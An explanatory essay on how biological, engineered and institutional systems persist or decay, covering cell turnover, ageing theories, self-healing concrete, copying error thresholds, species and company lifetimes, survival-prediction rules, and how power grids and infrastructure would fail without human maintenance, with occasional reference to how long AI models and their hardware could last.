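Cells maintain their proteins mainly by replacing them. They tag faulty proteins, break them down into amino acids and build new proteins from them. An adult recycles some 250 to 300 grams of protein a day this way, about three times what a typical diet supplies. The body also replaces around 330 billion cells a day, mostly in the blood and the lining of the gut.

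The body replaces some of its parts slowly or not at all. Most neurons in the cerebral cortex have to last a lifetime. Heart muscle renews about 1 per cent of its cells a year in young adults and less than half that in old age. Some proteins at the centre of the eye's lens date from before birth, and the damage they accumulate contributes to cataracts.

Even the cells that supply replacements can fail. Sieburg, Cattarossi and Muller-Sieburg (2013), in *Lifespan Differences in Hematopoietic Stem Cells are Due to Imperfect Repair*, transplanted single blood stem cells into mice whose own blood-forming cells they had destroyed. Every other month, they measured how much of each mouse's blood came from the transplant. The 38 lines of cells lasted between 10 and nearly 60 months. In the model that fitted best, repair repeatedly lowered the failure rate, but the average rate rose gradually, and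 then the line quickly died out.

Nobody observed the repair in this experiment; it is inferred from the model. But the limit seems to be built in, because daughters of the same stem cell died out at the same time in different mice. Sieburg and colleagues suggest that this limit may protect against cancer, in which cells divide without limit. The longest-lived lines lasted longer than most mice do, so mice can't die only because these cells run out.

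### Why most bodies age anyway

In 1977 Kirkwood proposed the disposable soma theory to explain why evolution hasn't made bodies repair everything. The "soma" is the body apart from its reproductive cells. An organism has limited energy, so the more it uses for maintenance, the less it has for offspring. If cold, hunger and predators kill 90 per cent of a population of mice every year, only one mouse in a thousand reaches the age of three. A gene that kept three-year-old bodies in good condition but reduced earlier litters would benefit almost no mice, and natural selection would remove it.

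*On the heterogeneity of human populations as reflected by mortality dynamics* (Avraam, Arnold and colleagues, 2016) describes two other evolutionary explanations. One is that mutations which do harm only late in life build up because selection hardly acts on them. The other is that selection favours some genes for their early benefits despite the harm they do later. All three explanations could be true at once, and only Kirkwood's depends on how much energy repair takes. Many laboratory animals live longer when they get less food, which is awkward for his theory because they then have less energy for repair. Defenders of the theory reply that in a famine an animal does better to postpone breeding and maintain its body until food returns.

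Some animals hardly seem to age. In 2015, Ralf Schaible and colleagues reported on 2,256 hydra, which are small freshwater polyps. The hydra were in 12 groups, the oldest of which was more than 41 years old. Death rates were well below 1 per cent a year and didn't rise with age, and fertility didn't decline systematically. At a constant death rate of 0.5 per cent a year, hydra would live 200 years on average. Predators and changing conditions kill wild hydra much sooner.

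Hydra achieve this by replacing nearly all their cells. Their stem cells divide continually, and older cells move towards the ends of the body, where the animal sheds them, or into buds that become new animals. Hydra replace even their nerve cells, which would be much harder for an animal that stores decades of learning in the connections between particular neurons. Hydra's ability to renew themselves can also depend on how they reproduce. One species, *Hydra oligactis*, deteriorates and dies within months after a drop in water temperature triggers sexual reproduction, which is the kind of trade-off the disposable soma theory predicts.

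Naked mole-rats are more closely related to humans than hydra are. Graham Ruby and colleagues found in 2018 that the death rate of more than 3,000 captive mole-rats stayed near 1 in 10,000 a day after maturity, with no clear rise over decades. This is weaker evidence than the hydra experiment, because few of the animals had reached the greatest ages. Chemical marks on mole-rat DNA also change with age, so something in the animals is ageing even if their risk of death isn't rising.

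These animals show that repair can keep pace with damage for decades. Most species therefore appear to age largely because they use limited resources for things other than repair, and an engineer could devote more to repair.

### Materials that heal

Engineers have built some self-repair into materials. The usual historical model is Roman concrete, some of which has stood for nearly two thousand years. It contains white lumps of lime that historians often attribute to careless mixing. Seymour, Maragh and colleagues argued in *Hot mixing* (2023) that the lumps help the concrete heal. When a crack runs through a lump, water dissolves some of its calcium, which then crystallises as calcite and fills the crack.

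Researchers tested self-healing in new concrete made to a Roman-inspired recipe. According to the American Ceramic Society, they broke samples, put the halves back together with a gap of about half a millimetre, and ran water through. After 30 days, calcite had filled the crack in the sample with lime lumps and water no longer flowed through it, while the sample without them still leaked. MIT News reports that healing took only two weeks. Both accounts show that the material can seal a narrow crack when it has plenty of water, but sealing a leak is easier than restoring strength.

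Zhu, Chae and colleagues (2026) support part of the explanation in *Mineralized carbonates contribute to the millennial durability of Roman concrete*. In concrete from a latrine at Hadrian's Villa near Rome, they found calcite that had grown into the pores and small cracks, but no direct evidence that the builders had deliberately used the hot-mixing method Seymour and colleagues propose. They also warn against concluding that Roman concrete is better than modern concrete. The main threat to modern structures is corrosion of the steel inside them, and the Roman structures have no steel. We also see only the Roman buildings that survived.

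The lime lumps in the latrine had turned entirely to calcite, so the concrete had used up its original supply of reactive lime. *Bioinspired self-healing materials*, a 2018 review, reports that concrete in general holds a limited amount of healing material and needs water to activate it. This is the spares problem again, because repair stops when the material in the wall runs out. One way around this is to build channels into the wall that work like blood vessels. De Nardi, Annear and colleagues (2026), in *Nanolime dispersions as active agents in self-healing lime mortars*, study mortar with channels that deliver fine particles of lime to the damage. The channels can be refilled, but something outside the wall has to supply the lime.

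Other materials heal by re-forming their own bonds, without using up a stored supply. In 2022 Alexander Snyder, Jason Patrick and colleagues described a fibre composite containing a plastic that melts and rejoins when built-in heaters warm it. It recovered from internal splitting 100 times, about ten times as often as earlier composites of this kind, and each repair took minutes. But the heaters need power and a control system, and the process repairs only one type of damage. None of these materials can replace a worn bearing or a burnt-out chip.

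### Do complex systems rot?

The economist Robin Hanson argues in an undated essay on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that replacing parts may not be enough to keep a system going if its design gets worse. Owners who spend enough can keep simple modular things, such as cars and buildings, in nearly original condition indefinitely. But firms, legal systems, large programs and other complex systems keep changing to suit new conditions, and their parts become entangled. Each change makes the next one harder, and replacing individual parts doesn't undo this. Hanson calls this rot, and thinks nobody knows how to prevent it at a reasonable cost.

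Replacing parts can keep a machine in service for decades. The last B-52 bomber left the factory in 1962, and the US Air Force plans to fly the aircraft into the 2050s with new engines and radar. The old engines hang in pods under the wings, so engineers can replace them without redesigning the whole plane. The air force can keep replacing parts only because industry still makes them.

Software is a better test of the second half, because its instructions don't wear out. A stored program can run exactly as before if someone preserves or imitates the computer it was written for. One commenter on Hanson's essay objects that "software rot" isn't real, unlike technical debt, the future work that programmers create by taking shortcuts. But Hanson's argument holds with technical debt alone, because a program becomes harder to change if programmers keep adding to it faster than they tidy it up.

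Some programs have lasted for decades. Donald Knuth wrote the typesetting program TeX in 1978 and later froze its design, and it now receives only occasional corrections. Hanson makes an exception for cases like this, where small, simple software runs in a stable environment. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, fits that exception less well. It has grown from about 10,000 lines of code in 1991 to some 40 million, and thousands of programmers still adapt it to new hardware every year.

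Hanson also makes an exception for systems that receive "crazy amounts of redesign effort", and Linux might qualify. But then no surviving system could count against his claim, because we could always attribute its survival to unusual effort. A fair test would measure whether a typical change costs more as a system ages, after allowing for its size. Hanson's essay includes no such measurements. Rewriting old code could also become much cheaper if AI did most of the work.

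Repair itself could also cause decay. Spinellis (2005), in *Self-Healing Systems Will Age*, argues that software which improvises its own fixes becomes less predictable, and that these uncertainties accumulate as they do in an ageing body. Spinellis would rather have engineers test systems thoroughly and plan for known failures, as when a second disk takes over from a broken one. The argument is a good reason to distrust improvised fixes, but it applies less to a program that can return to a tested state by restarting or reinstalling itself from a clean copy, which no adult animal can do.

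An AI model with fixed weights could reset itself in this way as long as it had a good copy and working hardware. A model that kept learning would lose whatever it had learned since the copy was made. It could keep more recent copies, but these would preserve any faults it had picked up. Hanson similarly guesses that "ems", his hypothetical computer copies of human brains, would become mentally rigid after a few centuries of experience and have to be replaced by fresh scans of young people.

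## How species, firms and technologies last longer than their members

In Hanson's account, emulated minds that had grown old and rigid would be replaced by fresh scans. Biological lineages persist in much the same way. Their members age and die, but the lineage continues if they leave enough working copies first.

"Enough" means an average of more than one copy per member. Suppose the average is 1.1 and the number of copies each member leaves follows a Poisson distribution. A line founded by a single member still has an 82 per cent chance of dying out, because the early members can easily leave no copies. With 20 founders the chance falls to 2 per cent, and with 50 to less than one in 10,000. But if the average is one or lower, the line eventually dies out however many founders it had.

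### How accurate the copies must be

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen showed that copying errors limit how much information a line of replicating molecules can preserve. *Extended error threshold mechanism in quasispecies theory via population dynamics* (2024) derives this limit, the error threshold, by counting offspring. Suppose an organism carries L units of information, copies each one wrongly with probability u, and leaves σ offspring before it dies. Suppose also that any copying error is fatal.

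1. The chance that a copy contains no errors is (1 − u)ᴸ.
2. Each parent therefore leaves σ(1 − u)ᴸ perfect copies on average.
3. The line can last only if this number is greater than one.
4. Taking logarithms, and assuming that u is small, this means that L must be less than about ln σ / u.

With two offspring and an error rate of 1 per cent, the maximum length is 69 units. An organism with 50 units would leave 1.21 perfect copies on average, so its line could grow. One with 100 units would leave 0.73, and its line would die out. In Eigen's model, σ measures how much faster the best sequence multiplies than the rest of the population. Beyond the threshold, mutants displace the best sequence and selection can no longer preserve it.

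More accurate copying raises the limit on genome length much more than higher fertility does. Having ten offspring instead of two would raise the limit from 69 units to only about 230, whereas cutting the error rate to a tenth would raise it to about 690. *Quantitative Nonequilibrium Pathway from Fundamental Physics* (2026) puts the error rate without proofreading at between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, which would limit a genome to roughly 100 to 1,000 units. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) describes a resulting paradox for early life. Organisms needed enzymes to correct their copying errors, but a genome long enough to encode them would have been too long to copy without them.

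According to *Rigorous mathematical analysis of the quasispecies model* (2017), the formula holds only if one sequence is best and all the others are equally inferior, so it can't be applied to every genome. Real genomes tolerate mutations better than this condition implies. A human child has some 60 to 70 new mutations among about six billion letters of DNA, so hardly anyone inherits an error-free copy, but most of these mutations do little or no harm.

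### Copying without errors

Computers can avoid Eigen's limit by checking each copy. Before copying a file, a program calculates a checksum, a short number that depends on every bit in the file. It then calculates the copy's checksum and, if the two differ, copies the file again. With a 256-bit checksum, the chance that a randomly corrupted copy would pass is about 1 in 10⁷⁷, so u is effectively zero and the formula sets no practical maximum length.

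An AI model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 16 trillion bits. Manufacturers of large hard drives typically promise no more than one unreadable bit in every 10¹⁵, so reading the whole model once would carry a risk of about 1.6 per cent that a bit can't be read. Even before any checking, that error rate is roughly ten million times lower than the human mutation rate per generation.

But accurate copying is not enough for a model to last. If drives and chips fail and nothing replaces them, each copy eventually leaves fewer than one successor on average, and the line ends even if every copy was perfect.

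Perfect copying also produces no variation for natural selection to act on. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, but the rest make adaptation possible. A line of models with identical weights changes only when a person or another AI retrains or edits one. These changes can be far larger and faster than mutations, and can target a particular problem.

### How long species last

Fossils are the best evidence of how long evolved lineages last. In *Q&A*, the ecologist Robert May (2012) lists estimates of about one million years for the average mammal species and five to ten million for marine invertebrates. *Using the Fossil Record to Evaluate Timetree Timescales* gives 2.3 million years for North American mammals, based on more than 3,000 fossil species, and about 15 million for cycads, a group of palm-like plants.

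A species can disappear from the fossil record while its lineage continues. May mentions the early horse *Eohippus*, which evolved through a series of differently named species into the modern horse. Palaeontologists count each of the earlier species as extinct, although the modern horse descends from them.

In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen found that a group of organisms' risk of extinction hardly changed with its age, though he had set out to show that older groups run a higher risk. *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves* (Van Valen, 1979) restates that the chance of extinction was constant, within the observed error, in almost every ecologically similar group he could examine, though it differed from group to group. This is the exponential law again, with a hazard rate of λ and a half-life of ln 2/λ. With a half-life of two million years, the figure *Forty years later* uses for species,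 about 90 per cent of any set of species would be gone after 7.4 million years.

Species may avoid aging because new members continually replace old ones, which keeps wear from building up in the line. It is harder to explain why species don't become less likely to go extinct as they adapt. Van Valen proposed that each species' rivals, predators and parasites are adapting too, so it has to keep evolving just to hold its position. He called this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. Solé (2022) recounts in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)* that several journals rejected Van Valen's paper and that he founded his own journal to publish it. Solé also describes a rival "Court Jester" account, in which unpredictable changes in climate and geology cause most extinctions over long periods.

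Later tests mostly support a constant risk of extinction, at least for mammals. Žliobaitė's *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion* (2024) plots how many fossil species survived to each age in the six largest mammal orders. On a logarithmic scale, the plots are close to straight lines, as they would be if the risk were constant. Among humans and their extinct relatives, the risk seemed to rise with a species' age, but the data are sparse, and Žliobaitė suspects that researchers may have divided these fossils into too many species.

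A straight line can also come from a mixture of groups with different extinction rates. In Van Valen's simulations, a mixture of two equally large groups was hard to distinguish from a single group unless their extinction rates differed by a factor of about three. Some groups clearly depart from the law. *What does evolutionary age have to do with a species extinction* (Nautilus, 2025) reports a University of Zurich study of 20,000 fossils in which younger species of sharks and rays were more likely to die out than older ones.

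### How long companies last

Companies have a much shorter record, but a more complete one. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, studied more than 25,000 companies traded on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They measured a company's life from its first reported sales to its last. A company's chance of dying in a given year was roughly the same at any age, except that fewer companies than expected disappeared in their first few years on the market. The half-life was about ten years in every business sector, although estimates ranged from seven to twelve depending on the method.

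With a half-life of exactly ten years, a company has to get through ten half-lives to reach its hundredth year, and the chance of that is 1 in 2¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Small differences in the half-life have large effects over such periods:

| Half-life | Companies reaching 100 years | Companies reaching 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 400 million |
| 10 years | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
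| 12 years | 1 in 320 | 1 in 100,000 |

Daepp and colleagues extrapolate that about 1 in 22,000 companies would reach 100 years. They use a hazard rate of 0.1 a year, which means a half-life of just under seven years. That rate matches their estimate from companies that both appeared and disappeared during the study, a sample that exaggerates the risk because it leaves out the survivors.

No row of the table accounts for the oldest firms. The Japanese builder Kongo Gumi, reputedly founded in AD 578, went into liquidation in 2006 after about 1,428 years. If firms had a constant half-life of ten years, the chance of one lasting that long would be about 1 in 10⁴³. *On the Mortality of Companies* extrapolates from other data to a maximum company life of 283 years, leaving aside mergers and takeovers, and Kongo Gumi lasted five times as long. Some firms must face much lower risks than the typical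 listed company, and we can learn almost nothing about them from the average rate.

How long firms last also depends on what counts as death. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45 per cent of the disappearances in Daepp and colleagues' data, and bankruptcy and liquidation together for only 8 per cent. If only bankruptcy and liquidation counted, and they occurred at a constant rate, the half-life would be about 125 years instead of ten. That figure is probably too high, because some companies that left the data for other reasons may have failed too. But a firm that merges may keep its factories, staff and products, much as *Eohippus* left descendants under other names.

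A technology can outlive the firms that make it, as long as someone keeps reproducing the design. Many of the processors in today's servers can still run instructions that Intel introduced in 1978, although nearly all the chips from that year have gone to scrap. Technologies die out when people stop copying them. The Byzantines used an incendiary weapon called Greek fire for centuries, but kept the recipe so secret that nobody now knows exactly what it was.

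### Familiar shocks and new ones

A lineage that copies itself well can still end because conditions change. May notes that about one bird or mammal species a year has gone extinct over the past century. There are some 15,000 such species, so at that rate the average species would last about 15,000 years. (May divides by 1,400 species instead and gets about 1,000 years, which doesn't fit his own totals.) On either figure, animals whose relatives lasted a million years or more now face a far higher risk of extinction, because people have changed their surroundings faster than most of them can adapt. Firms sometimes adapt by changing what they do, as Nintendo has since it began in 1889 as a maker of playing cards.

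In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, the physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle offer a reason why long success in one environment may be a poor guide to the next. They argue that natural selection and engineering both produce systems that cope very well with the shocks they were tuned to and very badly with others. Their model is a forest on a square grid. When a spark hits a tree, it burns that tree and every tree connected to it, and the aim is to have as many trees as possible left afterwards. Gaps between the trees act as firebreaks, but each gap takes the place of a tree.

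The best layout of firebreaks depends on where sparks usually land. Suppose a forester has two fields of 66 trees each, and enough firebreaks to divide them into 12 blocks. A spark burns one whole block, and 99 per cent of sparks land in the first field. If the forester divides that field into 11 blocks of six trees and leaves the second undivided, each spark burns 6.6 trees on average, compared with 11 if all 12 blocks are equal. If the weather changes and 99 per cent of sparks land in the second field, the average loss rises to about 65 trees per spark with the uneven layout but stays at 11 with the equal one.

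Carlson and Doyle found the same sensitivity on their grid. Most fires were small when sparks followed the pattern the firebreaks were tuned to, but large fires became more common than small ones when sparks fell uniformly. A single tree in the wrong place could also carry a fire across a break. They got similar layouts by optimising the firebreaks directly and by adding one tree at a time wherever it most improved the expected result, a process that resembles natural selection. They think this explains why a power grid can survive most faults but occasionally collapses after a minor one, and why organisms that tolerate a lot of damage can die from a change in one gene.

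They stress that the forest isn't a realistic model of any particular system. Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues (2020) found a related trade-off in a different class of models in *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks*. A large network could respond efficiently to signals or withstand changes to its own connections, but it could not do both as well as possible.

The fossil evidence is mixed. According to *Multiple drivers and lineage-specific insect extinctions during the Permo–Triassic*, an insect lineage's age did not affect its extinction risk in the stable periods before and after the mass extinction of about 252 million years ago, but older lineages were more likely to disappear during the crisis. The study suggests that these older lineages may have been adapted to earlier conditions. *Dinosaur biodiversity declined well before the asteroid impact* reports a similar change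 among dinosaurs, whose older species fared worse in the group's last ten million years. In the dog family, *Dietary specialization is linked to reduced species durations* links specialised diets to shorter-lived species. These findings fit Carlson and Doyle's argument, but the sharks and rays, whose younger species were more vulnerable, fit it less easily.

Unlike natural selection, engineers can prepare for a shock that has never happened. Aircraft makers, for example, design wings to withstand one and a half times the greatest load they expect in service. The extra strength adds weight, so owners have to be willing to pay for it. A data centre may run cheaply because it is designed on the assumption that technicians and suppliers will always be available. Its record of reliable service shows how it copes with storms and failed drives, but gives hardly any indication of how it would fare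 without technicians and suppliers.

### Survivors and comparisons

Arguments that evolved systems last usually start from living species, such as oaks and horseshoe crabs. Solé cites an estimate that around 99 per cent of species that ever lived are extinct. Choosing examples from the remaining 1 per cent leaves out nearly every failure.

Even a random sample of living species would overstate how long species last. Van Valen points out that a species that lasts longer is more likely to be alive at any given moment. If species lasted two million years on average with a constant risk of extinction, those alive at a random moment would last an average of four million years from origin to extinction. The same bias affects a list of companies trading today.

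Survivorship can also make members of a population seem to get tougher with age. *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera* (Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues, 2026) examines marine genera, the groups one level above species. Older genera were more likely to survive extinction events. The study simulated the fossil record by giving each genus a fixed toughness when it appeared. At each of 84 events, the simulation removed as many genera as went extinct in the real record, starting with those that had the lowest combined toughness and luck.

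This model accounted for 64 per cent of the variation in survival between genera of different ages. Letting toughness grow or shrink over time hardly improved the fit. The older genera survived better because earlier events had removed the weak ones, just as the overall hazard fell in the mixed group of machines although no machine had become safer. Luck also mattered, since in about 57 per cent of the simulated extinctions the genus was tough enough to have survived with average luck. The result applies to the genera as a whole, so some individual lineages may still have become more resistant.

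Life as a whole is a stronger example of persistence than any species. It has lasted nearly four billion years, while individual lineages have split and died out. But it is only one example, and a biased one, because nobody would be here to observe it if life on Earth had ended early. Because of this bias, *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* checks its estimate of the human extinction rate against the records of other species, which are less exposed to it.

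The record of machines is distorted in a different way, because few manufacturers try to make them last. In the 1920s the leading makers of light bulbs agreed to limit the life of a standard bulb to 1,000 hours, when many had lasted 1,500 or more. The limit also had a technical basis, since a filament that runs cooler lasts longer but gives less light for the same power. A bulb in a fire station in Livermore, California, has been glowing faintly since 1901. It is as unusual among bulbs as Kongo Gumi is among firms, but it shows that the usual lifespan is partly a commercial choice. Similarly, in Kirkwood's theory of ageing, bodies get only as much upkeep as helps them reproduce.

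Even within one class of animals, the choice of comparison can change an estimate of average lifetime several-fold. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* lists fossil estimates for mammals of 1.8 and 0.4 extinctions per million species-years, which imply average lifetimes of about 560,000 and 2.5 million years. A third estimate, for genera rather than species, implies about six million years.

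An AI model could be compared with a species, a firm, a computer program or a crop. Maize is an evolved lineage some 9,000 years old, but it would probably die out within a few years if nobody sowed it, because its kernels stay fixed to the cob inside a husk. It has lasted because farmers wanted it, and engineered lineages have likewise lasted because people wanted them. To judge whether a lineage could last without people, it is more useful to know whether it needs them to keep it going than whether it evolved.

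### How little age alone can predict

If we can't settle on what to compare a technology with, we might try to predict its future from its age alone. The Lindy rule, named after a New York delicatessen, holds that the longer something non-perishable has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) makes the rule exact by setting the expected remaining life at age L to aL, where a is a constant. The hazard rate is then (1 + 1/a)/L, which falls as the technology ages, and the chance of surviving from age L to a later age M is (L/M)^(1 + 1/a).

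The transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, is nine years old, as Google researchers published it in 2017. If a is 1, a technology of that age will last another nine years on average. But a few very long-lived technologies raise that average, and such a technology has an even chance of disappearing within 3.7 years. We can't use the rule to determine a, or whether the hazard falls with age at all. The hazard was roughly constant for the companies in Daepp and colleagues' study, so a company's age didn't help predict how much longer it would last.

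The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a more general method in 1993. He assumed that we observe a phenomenon at a random moment in its life. There is then a 95 per cent chance that between 2.5 and 97.5 per cent of its life has passed, which means that its remaining life is between 1/39 and 39 times its current age. For a nine-year-old technology, that interval runs from about 12 weeks to 351 years.

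Gott's best-known example is the Berlin Wall, which he visited in 1969, when it was eight years old. Using a 50 per cent interval, from one third of its age to three times its age, he predicted that it would stand for between two and two-thirds and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later. One success is weak evidence for the method, because a 50 per cent interval should be wrong half the time. For our technology, the 50 per cent interval would be three to 27 more years.

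The chance that the technology survives depends heavily on which rule we choose, especially over long periods:

| Assumption about a nine-year-old technology | Chance of lasting 10 more years | Chance of lasting 100 more years |
|---|---|---|
| Gott's rule | 47% | 8% |
| Lindy rule with a = 1 | 22% | 0.7% |
| Constant hazard with a ten-year half-life | 50% | 0.1% |

*Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* objects that Gott ignores everything we know about a phenomenon except its age. His rule gives a 90-year-old woman an even chance of living between 30 and 270 more years. Life tables show that she is very unlikely to live another 20. A sequel with the same title, *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), identifies the error more precisely. Before we learn something's age, we can soundly assume that we are observing it at a random moment in its life. Once we know the age,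 the prediction depends on how long such things usually last, which we can't infer from that assumption. If every product of a certain kind lasted exactly ten years, a nine-year-old one would have one year left, even if we came across it at a random moment.

Gott's rule is therefore easiest to defend when we know only something's age. We know much more about AI, including what its computers need each day and how often their parts fail, and these facts could considerably narrow the range of 12 weeks to 351 years.

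## What happens to power grids and other infrastructure without maintenance

An AI's computers need electricity more urgently than anything else. A chip may work for years without repair, but it stops immediately when it loses power. The power supply depends on fuel, cooling water, pumps and roads, which would fail at different rates without maintenance. Some of that maintenance is already automated. The rest requires either a decision, which software could make, or someone on site with tools and parts.

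The failures would probably come in this order, though nobody has ever left a large grid unattended to time them:

| Time without people | What fails | What is already automatic | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds to hours | The balance of the grid | Small adjustments to output, emergency disconnections | Schedule power stations, order power cuts, restart the grid |
| Hours to weeks | Fuel and cooling | Emergency shutdown, starting of backup generators | Deliver fuel, free frozen or jammed equipment |
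| Weeks to months | Filters, screens, lubricants | Alarms, some cleaning of screens | Change filters, top up fluids, remove debris |
| Years to decades | Lines, pipes, bridges, buildings | Some monitoring by sensors | Cut back trees, paint, patch, replace |

### Keeping the grid in balance

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so power stations have to match what customers use from moment to moment. When demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down, and the frequency of the current drops below its normal 60 cycles a second in North America or 50 in Europe. Governors on generators with spare capacity raise output within seconds. If the frequency falls too far, relays cut off blocks of customers. Both responses are automatic, but operators deal with slower problems by starting more power stations or ordering power cuts.

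In the early hours of 15 February 2021, extreme cold disabled so many Texan power stations that the state came within five minutes of a possible total blackout. According to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages*, the official inquiry by NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, the frequency fell below 59.4 hertz at 1:51 a.m. This started a nine-minute timer that would disconnect many generators. Operators ordered repeated power cuts, and the frequency recovered after four minutes and 23 seconds. If the timers had run out, the grid would have lost another 17,000 megawatts, more than a quarter of what it was then producing.

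The automatic cuts hardly helped, because they start at 59.3 hertz and the lowest frequency recorded that night was 59.304. A few relays acted slightly early and cut off 276 megawatts of demand. By 2 a.m. the operators had ordered cuts of 10,500 megawatts. Without those ordered cuts, the frequency would probably have fallen far enough to trigger the first automatic cut, about 5 per cent of demand. This automatic cut might have saved the grid, but NERC warns that such a sudden cut could also have made the frequency overshoot and knocked out more generators. The operators mainly decided how much demand to cut and when, so suitable software might have done as well.

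The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 happened too fast for operators to stop. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), from the association of European grid operators, attributes it to a combination of factors that made the voltage rise out of control. Voltage depends on reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power brings the voltage down. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives the sequence:

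1. Soon after noon, power began to swing back and forth across the grid. Operators damped the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which also raised the voltage.
2. From 12:32, some large wind and solar plants reduced their output. Under Spanish rules they absorbed reactive power in proportion to output, so they now absorbed less, and the voltage rose further.
3. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected because of the high voltage, and the grid lost 355 megawatts of generation.
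4. This raised the voltage for the remaining plants and more of them disconnected, with 727 megawatts going 19 seconds later and 928 in the two seconds after that.
5. By 12:33:24 the last link to France had disconnected and the grid had collapsed.

Automatic power cuts worked as designed but couldn't stop the collapse, because they are designed for shortages and cutting off customers tends to raise the voltage. Spain had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but only about 58 per cent of their capacity was in use at 12:32. Operators had to switch on the rest by hand and ran out of time. EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry, found that Spain had not widely automated this kind of switching, and the expert panel recommends doing so. On this point, the blackout supports more automation and gives no reason to think a grid needs people in its control room.

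Restarting the grid took much more human work. Most power stations need electricity to start, so engineers begin with the few that don't, build small working networks around them and then join these together. Power Magazine reports that this failed in several Spanish regions, which had to wait for power from their neighbours. France and Morocco also supplied power. Parts of Spain had no electricity for up to 16 hours, and failed phone connections to power stations and local networks slowed the work.

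If all the neighbouring grids had gone down too, nobody could have supplied power from outside. A grid with nobody to restart it would stay down after its first total blackout, even if its equipment were in good condition. It would therefore last only until the first disturbance that its automatic controls couldn't handle.

### Fuel and cooling

The Texas crisis lasted for days partly because gas and electricity supplies failed together. According to FERC and NERC's (2021) summary of the inquiry, Texan gas production fell 70.1 per cent below its January average. Frozen equipment was one cause, but loss of electricity accounted for 21.5 per cent of the production declines. Most gas wells and processing plants had no protection from the power cuts, so cuts meant to save the grid also reduced the fuel for its power stations. Water supplies also suffered. The city of Denton lost its gas supply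 and had to cut power to its own pumping stations.

Software alone could not have fixed many of the faults. On a neighbouring grid, six inches of uninsulated tubing froze at an 899-megawatt gas plant, which lost about a quarter of its output and later stopped. A controller could easily detect a fault like this, but someone would have to thaw the tube.

Power stations would run short of fuel even in mild weather. Most gas plants store little fuel on site and depend on a steady flow through pipelines. Coal plants often have enough for weeks, but workers have to push the coal onto conveyors and remove the ash. Nuclear reactors need new fuel only every 18 to 24 months, but a reactor normally shuts down when it loses its connection to the grid, and then it needs power instead of supplying it. A week after shutdown, a large reactor still gives off several megawatts of heat, and in most designs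 electric pumps have to carry that heat away.

Tolomia (2026) estimates in *20 things that happen to the planet when humans aren't around* that the backup diesel generators at nuclear plants have about a week's fuel, and that reactors would overheat within one to two weeks of the last operator leaving. The article gives no source for these figures, and fuel stocks differ between plants, but losing backup power can cause a meltdown, as it did in three reactors at Fukushima after the 2011 tsunami. Data centres have diesel generators too, typically with enough fuel for one to three days.

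Pumps also keep many underground structures dry. Tolomia reports that they remove around 13 million gallons of water from New York's subway on an average day, and that the tunnels would begin to flood within about 36 hours if pumping stopped. The subway's pumps start automatically but run on the same grid as the trains.

### Filters, screens and fluids

A power station with plenty of fuel and a stable grid would still run into smaller problems within weeks or months. Gas turbines take in air through filters that clog with dust. Large generators are often cooled with hydrogen, which leaks slowly, so staff have to top it up. Boilers need treated water, and bearings need clean oil.

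Plants that draw cooling water from a river have screens to keep out leaves and weed. Many have machines that clean the screens automatically, but the machines can jam, and someone has to take away what they collect. A river full of debris can also block every screen at once. Ma and Kvarfordt's estimate for this equipment is high because of this kind of common-cause failure.

Estimating how long a plant could run without this work is difficult because staff change filters and oil well before either would cause a breakdown. A pressure sensor can show that a filter is blocked, and an automatic system can reduce output or switch to a second filter. Once both are blocked, the plant needs a new filter and someone to fit it.

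### Trees, rust and rain

Over years, plants and weather would do most of the damage. In August 2003, overhead lines in Ohio sagged into trees that were only a few years overdue for trimming. The failures that followed cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Energy 2025 Fact Sheet* attributes about 80 per cent of American power outages to severe weather. Without crews to repair the lines, each storm would leave less of the network standing. Carlton Basmajian, a planning researcher quoted in Popular Science's *Without humans, what would happen to Earth?*, thinks even preservative-soaked wooden utility poles would last no more than 20 years.

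The Ukrainian city of Pripyat, which the authorities evacuated after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, has gone without upkeep for four decades. Tolomia describes buckled, overgrown streets and building foundations. Most of the concrete apartment blocks still stand, but their roofs leak and nothing in them works. Pripyat is poor evidence of how electrical equipment decays, because looters and salvage crews took much of it. Meanwhile, staff at the nearby power station kept its remaining reactors running, the last of them until December 2000, 14 years after the evacuation.

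Basmajian says that in some nearly abandoned parts of American cities, houses have caved in and trees have grown through them within a decade or two. He expects major highways to be among the longest-lasting traces of civilisation, whereas Tolomia expects most paved surfaces in wet and temperate climates to be substantially broken up in 10 to 20 years. Both could be right, because an archaeologist could recognise a road long after it had become too broken for a truck to deliver a transformer.

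### What surveys of maintained infrastructure leave out

The best figures on deterioration come from infrastructure that people still maintain. ASCE (2025) graded American infrastructure C overall, the best in the history of its report card, while ASCE's *Energy* (2025) lowered the grade for energy from C− to D+. Lichtenberg (2025) reports a Bank of America Institute estimate that 31 per cent of transmission lines and 46 per cent of local distribution equipment are past their useful life. Most of this equipment still carries power, so its age doesn't mean it is about to fail, but it needs a great deal of maintenance. Utilities spent $78.6 billion on transmission and distribution in 2023, according to ASCE, though some of that paid for new lines.

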